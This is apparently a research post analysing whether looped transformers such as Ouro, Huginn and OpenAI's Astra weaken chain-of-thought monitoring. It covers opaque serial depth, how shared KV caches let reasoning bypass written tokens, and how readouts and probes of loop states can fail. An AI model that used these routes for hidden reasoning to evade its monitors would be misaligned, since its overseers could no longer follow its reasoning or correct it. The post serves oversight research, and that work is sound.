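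The two versions of the reply are therefore in tension. The fewer weights a model has for a given amount of work, the more each weight may have to do, and a constraint that reduces what the network can compute may make its components harder to understand. If each loop used the layers differently, explaining a looped block could take as much work as explaining an untied network of equal depth. Ordinary attention heads also attend to different positions depending on the state, so the behaviour that Wu and colleagues found doesn't make a looped model harder to interpret than the untied network. It does mean that weight tying could reduce the work of interpretation much less than the parameter count suggests. The stable roles that Olszowiec and colleagues measured suggest that tying does reduce this work, but only for one layer per block and one fairly general description of what a head does.

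## How much sequential reasoning can go unwritten

The capacity argument and the weight-tying reply both compare a looped model with an ordinary one of equal depth. Much of the Astra discussion was about depth itself, on the view that oversight depends on how many steps a model can take in sequence before it has to write something down. On this view, it hardly matters whether those steps reuse the same weights, so looping is a concern only if it makes the model deeper.

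Anyone who knows a model's design can calculate its depth before training starts, which makes depth an attractive measure. But the result depends on what counts as a step and on how the model stores its keys and values. Researchers also disagree widely about how much depth is too much.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) sets out the basic argument as it applies to ordinary transformers. Information can move up from one layer to the next, or across from earlier positions to later ones through attention. Attention never carries information down to a lower layer, because attention at layer 10 reads only keys and values that layer 10 computed at earlier positions. A result that first appears at layer 90 can therefore reach layer 10 only if the model writes a token, which enters the next pass at the first layer.

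Suppose a problem needs 1,000 steps, each of which depends on the one before and takes one layer. A 96-layer model needs at least 11 passes, so its reasoning has to go through text at least ten times. More attention heads or wider layers don't help if the steps can't run in parallel.

Korbak and colleagues conclude from this that a transformer must use its written reasoning as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can by default understand what it writes. They call this the externalised reasoning property. The first claim follows from the architecture, while the second is an observation about training, since models learn to write by imitating human text and tend to keep using words roughly as people do.

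Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity to think out loud from a propensity to do so, which further training could remove. The necessity is more robust, but a model might still write down only the harmless part of its reasoning and do the rest in its hidden states, and some harmful actions may not need much reasoning at all. They also warn that new architectures could remove the necessity, and cite Coconut and Huginn as examples.

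### Counting the steps between tokens

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this argument into a number called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through something a person can interpret, such as a token. They don't simply count layers, because it isn't clear what a layer is. For example, an attention layer does more work in sequence than a normalisation step, and different designs bundle these operations differently.

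Instead, they treat the network as a circuit of very simple gates. A gate can combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function to a single number. Gates that don't need each other's results can work at the same time, so adding $n$ numbers in pairs takes $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ steps. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output. For a network $f$ with $S$ parameters,

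$$\mathrm{Depth}(f)=\min_{C}\ \max_{P\text{ in }C}\ \mathrm{Length}(P),$$

where $C$ runs over the circuits that compute $f$ and $P$ over the paths in each circuit. Because of the minimum, a clumsy implementation doesn't make a model count as deeper. The size of $C$ may grow only polynomially with $S$, which rules out a gigantic table that lists the right output for every possible input.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the count with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies and then applies a ReLU, which takes 2 steps. The second multiplies, adds four numbers in pairs and applies a ReLU, which takes $1+2+1=4$ steps. The output multiplies and adds, which takes $1+2=3$ steps. The depth is therefore at most $2+4+3=9$.

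To calculate a language model's opaque serial depth, researchers first mark some points as interpretable, normally the input and output tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path from one of these points to the next. In an ordinary transformer, this path is a single pass through the layers at the longest context the model can handle. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest possible circuit for a network of realistic size, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct one circuit and use its depth as an upper bound. They did this by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, with $T$ as the number of tokens in the context.

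| Model | Upper bound | At the longest context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | $4370+8\log_2 T$ | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | $6036+10\log_2 T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | $8482+16\log_2 T$ | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | $11322+20\log_2 T$ | 11,662 |

Context length has little effect on the depth. For the 27B model, increasing the context from one token to 131,072 adds only 340 steps, or 3%. Most of the depth comes from the layers, each of which adds up long lists of numbers several times. The researchers also released software that calculates bounds in a few seconds, but these are about 28% higher because the software misses some shortcuts.

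### Depth in other designs

The same definition shows how quickly some changes to the architecture would raise the limit. In this table, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ the width of the hidden state and $T_{\text{cot}}$ the number of reasoning steps before the answer. $O(\cdot)$ means "grows no faster than".

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | $O(L(\log T+\log D))$ |
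| Layers that pass a hidden state from token to token | $O((L+T)\log D)$ |
| Reasoning in hidden vectors, as in Coconut | $O(L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T+\log D))$ |
| Lasting memory stored as hidden vectors | No limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |
| Text diffusion with readable drafts | Depth of one pass |

Text diffusion models write all their tokens at once and revise them over several rounds. They count as shallow here because every round produces tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that these drafts may explain much less than a written argument of similar depth. Depth measures only how much sequential reasoning a model can do between readable points, so it doesn't capture how much a reader learns at each one.

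They also built a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only some of the parameters. Their software calculated a depth of 4,096 for this model and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of parameters per token. But the mixture-of-experts model has only 28 layers, which may explain part of the difference.

A looped transformer belongs in the first row of the table, with its unrolled depth in place of $L$, but this assumes that loop states are not interpretable. If Ouro-1.4B's states at the end of each loop counted as interpretable, its opaque depth would be that of 24 layers instead of 96. The proposed tests for interpretability give mixed results. One test is whether training pushed the state towards human-like text, and Ouro is indeed trained to predict the next token of human text at every loop. The other is whether an observer can answer questions about the model's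 reasoning from the state alone. Ouro does poorly on this test because readouts at the ends of its loops show candidate answers far more reliably than the steps that led to them, and later loops use information that the readouts miss. Counting all 96 layers is therefore safer.

### Adding loops to the count

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a more specific, fairly permissive rule for what counts as interpretable. A point in the computation qualifies only if it produces tokens of a kind that the model learned from human-readable data, and if training never sends gradients back through it. Loop states fail both conditions, since they are vectors and training adjusts them directly. Redwood Research calls the resulting measure NLS depth. It chose to count written reasoning as interpretable even if training has garbled it, so that a company can work out a model's depth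 before training it. As a result, a model with low NLS depth could still produce reasoning that is impossible to read.

For an ordinary transformer, NLS depth is roughly

$$L\,(4\lceil\log_2 D\rceil+\lceil\log_2 T\rceil+17).$$

Running a model's whole stack $k$ times per token multiplies its depth by $k$. Models such as Huginn loop only part of the stack, so for them $L$ should be the unrolled depth. The table applies the formula to several models with a context of 32,768 tokens. Not all of them can handle that much text, but using the same length makes them comparable.

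| Model | Layer applications per token | Approximate NLS depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B, one loop | 24 | 1,800 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 2,000 |
| Ouro-1.4B, four loops | 96 | 7,300 |
| GPT-3 | 96 | 8,400 |
| Huginn, 32 loops | 132 | 11,100 |
| Huginn, 64 loops | 260 | 21,800 |

Ouro-1.4B is thus about as deep as GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters. Redwood Research found no depth above 17,000 among open models that write out their reasoning, so Huginn, with only 3.5 billion parameters, would be deeper than all of them at 64 loops.

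Such figures are useful only for comparisons within one counting scheme. Redwood Research's detailed count for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half of the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated, mainly because Redwood's gates can do more in one step. Unimportant operations can also dominate the count. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeats a small normalisation procedure in each of its 61 layers, which adds 12,200 steps even though it handles only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned weights. Redwood Research regards this as a flaw in the definition.

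Loops create a similar problem. Huginn's state settles into a cycle, after which another loop changes almost nothing, yet each extra loop adds the same amount to the upper bound on depth. The true depth, meaning the depth of the shallowest equivalent circuit, might be much lower. A high upper bound therefore doesn't show that the model does anything sophisticated with its depth, though a low one can reassure people.

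Even so, looping can raise depth much faster than ordinary scaling has. In open models, Redwood Research found that depth has grown with about the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. Assuming that this number grows with the square root of training computation, depth grows with the eighth root of training computation. Computation for frontier models has risen about fivefold a year, which implies

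$$5^{1/8}\approx1.22,$$

or 22% more depth a year and a doubling every three to four years. A developer who runs the same stack twice gets that doubling at once.

### How a shared cache removes the limit

These calculations assume that each loop reads only what the same loop stored at earlier positions. In that case, information in a looped transformer can still move only up or across. If different loops share one KV cache, information can also move down without passing through text.

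Zhu and colleagues' cache experiment shows how. Suppose Ouro-1.4B is generating text and keeps only the last loop's cache. When it starts on a new token, layer 10 reads keys and values that layer 10 computed in loop 4 at earlier positions, from states that had already been through three full loops. The new position then does three more loops before layer 10 writes to the cache again, and the next token continues from there. Each token therefore adds $3\times24=72$ layer applications to the longest hidden path. After $n$ generated tokens, its length is

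$$96+72(n-1).$$

With separate caches, the path length stays at 96 however long the text is. With the shared cache, it reaches 72,024 after 1,000 tokens. The model still writes a token at every position, but reasoning along this path doesn't have to pass through any of them, so the tokens could in principle be filler.

Zhu and colleagues tested this arrangement to save memory, and it barely changed Ouro's GSM8K score (78.85, against 78.92 with all four caches). Averaging the four caches gave 78.73 and also removes the limit on depth, because the average includes the last loop's cache. Keeping only the first loop's cache would keep the limit, because no later loop could then pass anything to another position, but it drastically lowered the score. All three options cut cache memory to a quarter, so a developer who is short of memory has good reason to choose one of the two that remove the limit.

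The score shows only that Ouro tolerates a shared cache, not that it reasons along the hidden path. Its developers trained it with separate caches, so it couldn't have learned to use a shared one. A model trained with a shared cache from the start might learn to use it. Ouro also still needs all four caches while it reads the prompt, so the path would grow only with the text it generates.

Huginn has a similar option in which the loops share a fixed number of cache slots in rotation. With four slots and 32 loops, loop 5 overwrites what loop 1 stored, loop 9 overwrites what loop 5 stored, and so on, so the next token's first loop reads what loop 29 stored. Huginn can also start each token's loops from the previous token's final state instead of random noise, which passes hidden information along even more directly.

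Multiplying layers by loops gives the depth for a single token, so it would miss all of this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition captures it if applied to the whole generated answer. The two calculations give the same result in an ordinary transformer, so the difference is easy to overlook.

### What OpenAI has confirmed about Astra

In early September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had built Astra as a looped transformer. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, the article compared OpenAI's approach to Huginn's and said the company was limiting its use of the approach to keep the written reasoning legible. *OpenAI навчила Astra думати інакше*, RBC-Ukraine's account of the same article, adds that people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed similar approaches.

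OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded publicly within hours of the report. He complained of "confused reporting" and wrote that the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", but he neither confirmed nor denied that Astra loops. Raschka doubted the report because looping doesn't by itself hide a model's written reasoning, though the article had suggested that it does. He thought the journalist might have misunderstood looping or meant some other technique.

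Pachocki's statement rules out a model with hundreds of times the depth of earlier ones, at least between one token and the next. But OpenAI never published GPT-4's architecture, so outsiders know only the ratio. GPT-4 may be the wrong baseline for judging how big a change Astra is. Redwood Research thinks it plausible that OpenAI's best models just before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. At the historical pace of 22% a year, that increase would take about three and a half to five and a half years. Pachocki also didn't say whether he meant the depth for one token or for a whole answer, which would matter a lot if Astra's loops shared a cache.

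The post's author guesses that Astra runs three or four loops. A limit of twice GPT-4's depth would allow between two loops, if one pass through the stack is as deep as GPT-4, and four, if it is half as deep. This range depends on the assumed depth of a single pass, for which there is no public evidence.

Pachocki also called the monitoring of written reasoning fragile and said it was "trending in a negative direction, for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". He promised to write about those reasons soon. OpenAI has since reported a decline. Mint's *Caution*, an opinion column from the week after Astra's launch, quotes an OpenAI blog post as saying the company's ability to monitor Astra had "decreased" from the previous model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes a later system card that reports a further decline in some tests. A lower score doesn't show whether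 the architecture or the training caused the decline.

A more recent article, Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, reports that OpenAI recently changed its models' architecture to let them think for longer before each token of written reasoning. Either looping or adding more layers would fit that description. The article is about three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October. Two of them, Korbak and Balesni, had publicly supported Pachocki's statement about depth a month earlier. According to the article, all three had raised concerns about whether people could still follow the models' reasoning. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and that their dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns, which the researchers dispute.

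### Whether the number of loops is a dial

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, welcomed Pachocki's openness but pointed out that the statement would also be true of a model with a depth "dial" that OpenAI had set low for now. He asked whether OpenAI could easily get better performance by running Astra with many more loops, perhaps after a little fine-tuning. He also asked whether the model had made an unusually large jump in what it can do without writing out its reasoning, and whether the new design makes it natural to increase depth much further in the next training run.

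An ordinary model can't gain layers after training. With a looped model, a developer can do most of the training at a low loop count, which takes less compute, and then try a higher one. Whether this works seems to depend on the model's training. Huginn trained with loop counts that varied around a mean of 32, and it makes effective use of 64. Ouro trained with four loops, and this table shows how its Thinking versions performed on OlympiadBench when Zhu and colleagues ran more.

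| Loops | Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | Ouro-2.6B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71.6% | 76.4% |
| 5 | 72.3% | 71.9% |
| 6 | 69.5% | 69.2% |
| 8 | 66.8% | 39.3% |

The larger model lost almost half its score when run at twice its trained depth. So Ouro's number of loops can't usefully be increased at will, at least without further training. Greenblatt's question also covers fine-tuning, which this experiment didn't test. A company could answer much of his first question by saying which loop counts it used in training.

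As for his last question, developers of larger models have so far chosen fewer loops. Huginn averaged 32 in 2025, and Ouro used four later that year. Loopie, a model from July 2026 with 20 billion parameters, of which about 2 billion are active for each token, uses two. Raschka reports that the developers of Nanbeige4.2-3B also found two passes to be the best trade-off, because more passes brought hardly any gain and made training much slower. In smaller experiments, plain looped models got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine, while a stabilised version trained with up to 12. (The post's author had an AI model compile much of this survey and had not read most of the papers.)

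Four models from different groups, with different goals and budgets, are weak evidence for a trend. Loop counts can also mislead about depth, because the looped blocks differ in size. Ouro-2.6B has a greater unrolled depth with four loops than Huginn has with 32, so developers who use fewer loops over more layers may end up with deeper models. Still, results from Loopie and Nanbeige suggest that extra loops currently aren't worth the added compute, which gives companies little reason to run hundreds of them. Better training methods could change this.

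### How much depth is too much

Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote a post on whether early transformative AI systems will mainly reason in text. He counted a system as doing so if every path of more than 100,000 serial operations passes through a readable format such as words. He estimated that one pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 serial operations, so this threshold would allow about 250 passes between tokens.

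The number depends heavily on what counts as an operation. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so Roger's figure comes to about four operations per layer. Redwood Research counts about 88 steps per layer and about 8,400 for a whole pass. A limit of 100,000 of those steps would allow only 11 full passes. Comparing the threshold in Roger's post with a depth from Redwood Research's table would therefore give a result that is off by a factor of about 20.

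Geoffrey Irving, of the UK AI Security Institute, objects to any threshold of this kind. He asked experts in circuit complexity what one can conclude from a limit on depth, and they agreed that the limit has to be very low to be of much use. At a depth in the hundreds, he writes, "this is a fake bound". The post's author assumes he means hundreds of layers, not operations.

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for recognising regular languages supports Irving. It needs $4\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+5$ layers for $n$ symbols if the layers can differ. With 96 layers, $n$ can be as large as $2^{22}$, or about four million. A person who did this by hand would take four million steps in sequence, but the network combines them in pairs and needs only 22 rounds. A depth limit therefore says little about how long a piece of reasoning looks to a person. It restricts a model only on problems whose steps can't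 be combined in this way, and nobody has shown that planning something harmful is one of them. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a standard form of planning problem is probably hard for shallow circuits, but that result concerns the worst case as problems grow, not any particular plan.)

Irving's objection applies to ordinary models as well as looped ones. By his standard, ordinary models with about a hundred layers are already near the point where a depth limit stops guaranteeing anything, and Ouro-1.4B, with 96, is no worse. Roger needed his threshold of 100,000 operations as a definition for a forecast about what kind of AI people will build. It does separate models that write regularly from models that could reason through a whole task in hidden vectors, but it doesn't follow that every model below the threshold is safe to oversee.

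Comparing models by depth can still be useful without a threshold. If two models differ mainly in depth, the deeper one probably has more room for unwritten reasoning. A sudden jump in depth is therefore a reason to test how much more the new model can do without writing.

### What models can do without writing

The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. *Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) estimates time horizons for models that must answer without written reasoning. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports its finding that having 1.3 times as many layers is associated with a doubling of this no-reasoning time horizon.

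If that relation held generally, the horizon $H$ would grow as a power of the number of layers $L$:

$$H\propto L^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.3}\approx2.6.$$

A model with twice the depth would then have about six times the horizon, so a limit of twice GPT-4's depth would be much less reassuring than it sounds. But this estimate is very sensitive to the factor of 1.3. If doubling the horizon took 1.5 times as many layers instead, twice the depth would give only about 3.3 times the horizon.

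The post's author, who worked on the study, warns that the experiments with open models had several confounders and that the researchers aren't very confident in the number. Model size is a likely one. According to Redwood Research, the depth of open models grows with the number of active parameters to the power of 0.26. A model with 1.3 times the depth therefore typically has

$$1.3^{1/0.26}\approx2.7$$

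times as many active parameters, and often more training data as well. Much of the longer horizon could be due to these and not to the extra layers.

This matters especially for looped models, because looping adds depth without adding parameters. The post's author expects extra loops to lengthen the horizon more slowly than extra layers would. Saunshi and colleagues' results fit that expectation for stored facts, which their looped language models recalled less well than ordinary ones of equal depth, but count against it for their reasoning primitives, on which the looped models did better. Researchers could measure the effect directly by estimating the horizon of a model that works at many loop counts, such as Huginn, at each count. Because the weights would stay the same, size and training data couldn't explain any differences.

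Measuring what a model can do without writing out its reasoning also has problems. Redwood Research points out that a model may not use its full ability when it has to answer immediately, and that fine-tuning it to answer immediately may teach it new abilities. A company can also make this measurement only after training the model, whereas it can calculate depth from the design.

### What developers could disclose

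OpenAI knows most of the facts about Astra that outsiders are unsure of. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (10 September 2026) asks AI companies to report the opaque serial depth of all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. This includes internal prototypes, since a design is easier to abandon early. Companies would report the greatest depth in regular use and the depth of their most widely used models, preferably as multiples of an open model's depth. Outside evaluators would check the figures. They wouldn't need to see the architecture, because interviews with employees and a whistleblower channel could be enough.

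Under the proposal, companies would also disclose whether their agents exchange hidden vectors or parts of their KV caches, because some ways of sharing caches could allow a lot of hidden communication while adding little depth. Instead of reporting depth, a company could show how much a new design improves results without written reasoning and how much it improves results overall. Companies would regularly share evidence on how well they can monitor their models and let outside experts review it. They would also publish a policy on which architectures they consider risky, what tests those architectures would have to pass, and how they weigh performance against oversight.

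Pachocki's statement provides a small part of this. It gives depth only as a multiple of a closed model's depth, which nobody outside OpenAI knows, and the claim has no outside verification. Even a verified report would not fully answer Greenblatt's first question if it covered only the depths in regular use, because a model that runs four loops today might work just as well with 16. Redwood Research's definition of NLS depth mentions, as useful additional information, the greatest depth at which a model still performs well. For looped models, the report should include that figure, along with which loops can read each other's caches.

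## What a monitor can see in a looped model

Companies usually watch a running model with a monitor, often a second language model that reads the first one's reasoning and actions and raises an alarm if it finds a problem. With an ordinary reasoning model, the monitor has the prompt, the written reasoning and the actions. With a looped model, it could also use readouts of the loop states and probes trained on them, provided that whoever runs the monitor also runs the model. A customer who receives only text has no access to either.

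Looping could therefore hurt oversight by reducing what the model writes, or help it by adding something to look at.

### Whether a looped model still writes

Raschka points out that looping doesn't by itself stop a model from writing out its reasoning, but a looped model might write less. A larger model might also write less, and he gives the step from GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-5.6 Sol as an example.

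*LoopCoder-v2* comes closest to testing this at a useful size. Its developers trained four 7-billion-parameter coding models, with one to four loops, from scratch on the same 18 trillion tokens. The two-loop model scored 64.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, compared with 43.0% for the one-loop model and 27.6% for the three-loop model. The developers then fine-tuned a version of the two-loop model to write out its reasoning and compared it with the version that doesn't.

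| Coding benchmark | Two loops, no written reasoning | Two loops, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 35.4 | 62.3 |
| CRUX | 86.9 | 93.5 |
| MultiPL-E | 73.9 | 77.8 |
| FullStackBench | 47.2 | 49.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 23.7 | 26.4 |

So the loops did not make writing redundant, and a developer who wants the best scores has a reason to keep the text.

The developers go further and call the two methods complementary, with a joint gain larger than the sum of the separate gains. Checking this takes four scores. If $s_{\text{both}}$ is the score with a second loop and written reasoning, $s_{\text{loop}}$ and $s_{\text{text}}$ are the scores with only one of them, and $s_0$ is the score with neither, the extra benefit of combining them is

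$$s_{\text{both}}-s_{\text{loop}}-s_{\text{text}}+s_0.$$

For LiveCodeBench this comes to $62.3-35.4-s_{\text{text}}+27.4=54.3-s_{\text{text}}$. The developers say that written reasoning alone does not improve the one-loop model on these tasks, which would put $s_{\text{text}}$ at 27.4 or lower and the extra benefit at 26.9 points or more. But they give no score for that model with written reasoning. It would be surprising if writing didn't help it at all, since writing usually helps ordinary models a lot on hard problems.

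*LoopCoder-v2* also doesn't report how long the written reasoning was, so the two-loop model might write half as much as a one-loop model would, and the table would look the same. The paper is good evidence that looped models still gain from writing, but it doesn't show whether they write less.

To save time, these models also start each position's second loop from its own token's vector plus the loop state of the previous position. Hidden vectors therefore pass directly from one position to the next, which doesn't happen in Ouro. But each move to the next position uses up a loop, so this recurrence can't carry hidden reasoning through a whole document. With two loops of 14 layers, the longest hidden path is still 28 layers.

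### A looped model that writes nothing

A developer can train a model to reason in loops instead of in writing. In *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) started from an ordinary model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and placed 150 blank positions, in six blocks of 25, between the question and the answer. The whole model loops over these positions six times and then writes only the answer.

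The model was trained on both the final answer and the steps of a worked solution. For the steps, a readout was taken at every blank position after the last loop and compared with the worked solution, with the first block matched to the first step, the second block to the second, and so on. The table compares this model with the same base model trained to write its steps. On GSM8K, the worked solutions were either bare formulas or full sentences.

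| Test | Written steps | Looped blank positions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, trained on formulas | 71.5% | 70.0% |
| Average of three other mathematics sets, trained on formulas | 62.1% | 63.9% |
| GSM8K, trained on sentences | 68.4% | 68.1% |
| Reasoning time per problem, formulas | 339 ms | 133 ms |
| Reasoning time per problem, sentences | 964 ms | 141 ms |

A model trained to answer immediately got 38.3% on GSM8K, so the hidden steps improve accuracy a lot. Hiding the steps gives the developer faster answers with almost no loss of accuracy, but anyone who relies on reading the steps can no longer see any of them.

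Other looped models may not give the same result, for two reasons. First, the blank positions give this model a large workspace. In that respect it resembles Coconut more than Ouro, which loops only over positions that hold ordinary text. Second, this model needs worked solutions to learn from. Fan and colleagues had 385,000 school mathematics problems with solutions, nearly all short enough to fit into six steps. An agent that spends an hour repairing software has no such worked solutions to learn from, and its reasoning wouldn't fit into 150 positions.

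The hidden steps are also fairly readable. The readout's top token matched the worked solution at 70.9% of the solution's tokens, and the right token was among the top five at 85.8%. Training for this also improved accuracy. Without any error signal on the hidden steps, the model scored 63.3% on GSM8K, almost seven points lower than with the signal applied after the last loop. Applying the signal during the loops instead gave 68.2%. At least in this case, a developer who cared only about performance would have chosen the most readable version.

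A monitor would have to be careful with such a readout, because training scores each position separately, so the top tokens may come from different solutions. Take the earlier problem about Carmen's 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5. Suppose that worked solutions to problems like this start with $3\times10=30$ about as often as with $8\times5=40$. Then 3 and 8 are about equally likely in the first position, as are 10 and 5 in the third. The top tokens might be $3\times5=40$, even though each token comes from a correct solution. This is plausible, because Fan and colleagues found that the readouts gave some probability to valid solutions other than the one in the answer key. As with Coconut, the answer also may not depend on a step that the monitor can read.

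### Checking drafts before the last loop

If some reasoning moves from the text into the loops, a monitor might be able to inspect it there. Zhu and colleagues propose monitoring the drafts that an early loop produces in speculative decoding. A safety filter would examine each draft before the user sees any of it. If the filter found a violation, the system would stop or redirect the response. Otherwise, the last loop would check the draft as usual.

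The operator of an ordinary model can already hold back text until a filter has read it. A looped model also provides an early draft without extra training, so the filter can start before the later loops have finished. The filter could also examine drafts that the last loop replaces, which would otherwise leave no record.

But the last loop replaces some of the tokens, and the filter has to read those as well. If loop $s$ gives a drafted token $x$ the probability $p_s(x)$ and the last loop gives it $p_T(x)$, the standard test keeps the token with probability

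$$\min\!\left(1,\frac{p_T(x)}{p_s(x)}\right).$$

Suppose this is 90% for a typical token. An eight-token draft then stays unchanged with probability $0.9^8\approx0.43$, so more than half of drafts would contain something the filter hasn't checked. The tokens most likely to change are presumably those the model was uncertain about, as with the Quora pairs, where early labels predicted the final ones poorly.

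Zhu and colleagues' safety results suggest another problem. Ouro's answers to harmful requests were worse when it ran with fewer loops. If early drafts have the same weakness, the filter will sometimes stop a response that the later loops would have turned into a refusal. Such false alarms may be acceptable. They could also be rare, because each draft continues text that the last loop has already accepted, whereas in the safety tests the model wrote the whole answer with few loops. It's hard to say, because Zhu and colleagues give no detection or false-alarm rates for their proposal.

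### Logging the tokens that change

A commenter in the online discussion of Astra suggested a simpler method: decoding the state after every loop and passing the results to the monitor as side information. Another user had tried something like this on Ouro-2.6B and found that the output was the same after every loop for more than 95% of tokens. That user suggested highlighting only the remaining tokens, where later loops changed the output.

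Reading out the top token after every loop would take little extra compute or storage. In Ouro-1.4B, one readout takes about 100 million multiplications ($2{,}048\times49{,}152$). Four loops take around 5 billion, so reading out the first three as well as the last adds about 6%. Storing the top token from each loop needs 8 bytes per written token, or 80 kilobytes for a trace of 10,000 tokens. Storing the loop states for the same trace would take about 160 megabytes.

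How much it would narrow the search depends on the text. In a trace of 5,000 tokens, a monitor would have fewer than 250 to look at with 95%, and 400 to 850 with the 83% to 92% that Olszowiec and colleagues measured for Ouro-2.6B over six loops. For the Thinking version, the one that writes long traces, the range would be 500 to 1,350.

According to the user who tried it, the main weakness is that a change in the top token doesn't show why the token changed. Many of the changes also affected only the phrasing. Suppose a model writes that an account holds 12 dollars, but the top token after the first loop was 15. The later loops may have corrected an error or replaced a true figure with a false one. The log entry would be the same in both cases, so the monitor would have to check the account.

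A filter that selects positions where the top token changes between loops also misses positions where the top token stays the same while the loops prepare something for later tokens to read from the KV cache. In the LoopCoder models, the second loop at a position starts from the neighbouring position's state. A change would be even harder to interpret in these models, because the two readouts don't come from a single line of computation.

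Other commenters disagreed about how useful such logs would be. One expected them to clearly beat probes only if the model had trained with a variable number of loops. Another thought they would be better than nothing but much less useful than written reasoning, because the model's computation doesn't have to pass through the words in the log. Nobody seems to have measured how useful they are. One way would be to give the same monitor three versions of each trace: plain, with the changed tokens highlighted, and with an equal number of random tokens highlighted. The random version is needed because any highlighting might make a monitor more suspicious.

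### Harmful and benign prompts in Ouro's states

Probes don't depend on words, so they could in principle detect what readouts miss. The evidence that looping helps probes comes mainly from a safety experiment in the Ouro paper.

Zhu and colleagues first gave Ouro 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI test set and had GPT-4o rate each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The base models' responses became safer as the number of loops rose from one to eight, even beyond the four used in training. With four loops, three of the smaller Thinking model's responses (0.9%) and one of the larger one's (0.3%) got the worst rating, so the difference between them means little. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which has no loops, also had three such responses.

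To see why more loops helped, the researchers took 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, all beginning with "How to", and recorded Ouro-1.4B's state at the last token of each. They plotted these states with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The two groups moved further apart with each additional loop, and most of the unsafe responses came from questions whose states were near the border between the groups. This suggests that a monitor could watch for prompts whose states fall near this border.

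A plot doesn't show how well a detector would work, though. Two groups that overlap in the main directions of variation may be perfectly separable along another, so a trained probe might already have worked after the first loop. Zhu and colleagues don't report how well a classifier would do on these states, or on the words of the questions. If the wording makes the harm plain, a filter that reads only the prompt could catch it without access to the model. Chen and colleagues also found the opposite trend, with safety probes that got worse with more loops.

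### Why a perfect probe may show nothing about the loops

In *When Depth Adds Nothing* (ICML 2026), Fatima shows how misleading a probe can be without the right comparisons. She trained a looped model with 2.3 million parameters using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. Some prompts contained information about the reward, a leak she had planted in the task. She then trained linear probes on the states after every loop.

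The probes reached a perfect AUC of 1.0 at every depth. Taken alone, this looks like strong support for monitoring a looped model through its loop states. Fatima's comparisons changed the picture:

| What the classifier reads | AUC |
|---|---|
| Loop states of the trained model, at every depth | 1.0 |
| States of the same model before reinforcement learning | 1.0 |
| Input embeddings only, before any loop has run | 1.0 |
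| One bit recording whether the prompt contains the leak | 0.99 |

The model had not learned from this reward before reinforcement learning, so a probe that does equally well on that earlier model can't be detecting something learned from the reward. The embeddings are just the vectors of the prompt's tokens, so a probe that succeeds on them doesn't need the loops. Fatima registered the control on the earlier model in advance, which makes it less likely that she chose the comparison to suit the result.

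The last row shows how little there was left to find. For a yes-or-no feature, let $r$ be the share of positive cases in which it is present and $f$ the share of negative cases in which it is present. Its AUC is

$$\frac{1+r-f}{2},$$

so 0.99 means that $r-f=0.98$. Knowing whether the leak was in the prompt was almost enough to sort the cases perfectly. Fatima concludes that for this type of exploit and this architecture, the loops add nothing to what a monitor can learn from the input, and that every study of this kind should include a probe on the input layer.

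There is a general reason for her advice. If a model's loops don't start from random noise, its loop states follow entirely from its weights and the text so far. Let $x$ be that text, $h_t$ the loop states and $Y$ whatever the monitor wants to know. Then

$$I(Y;h_t)\le I(Y;x),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. Loop states can't contain more information about $Y$ than the text does. They can only make it easier to extract, by doing some of the computation that a simple classifier can't do itself.

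So a fair test needs a property that is hard to extract from the input. For example, an agent's prompt might list a budget, a series of past payments and a new request, and the probe would have to tell whether the request exceeds what is left. No single word reveals the answer, and a linear probe on the embeddings would do poorly because it would have to extract the amounts and do the sum. If a probe could read the answer after loop 3 but not from the embeddings, the loops would have added information a monitor could use. Fatima also identifies three classes of exploit where loop states should help.

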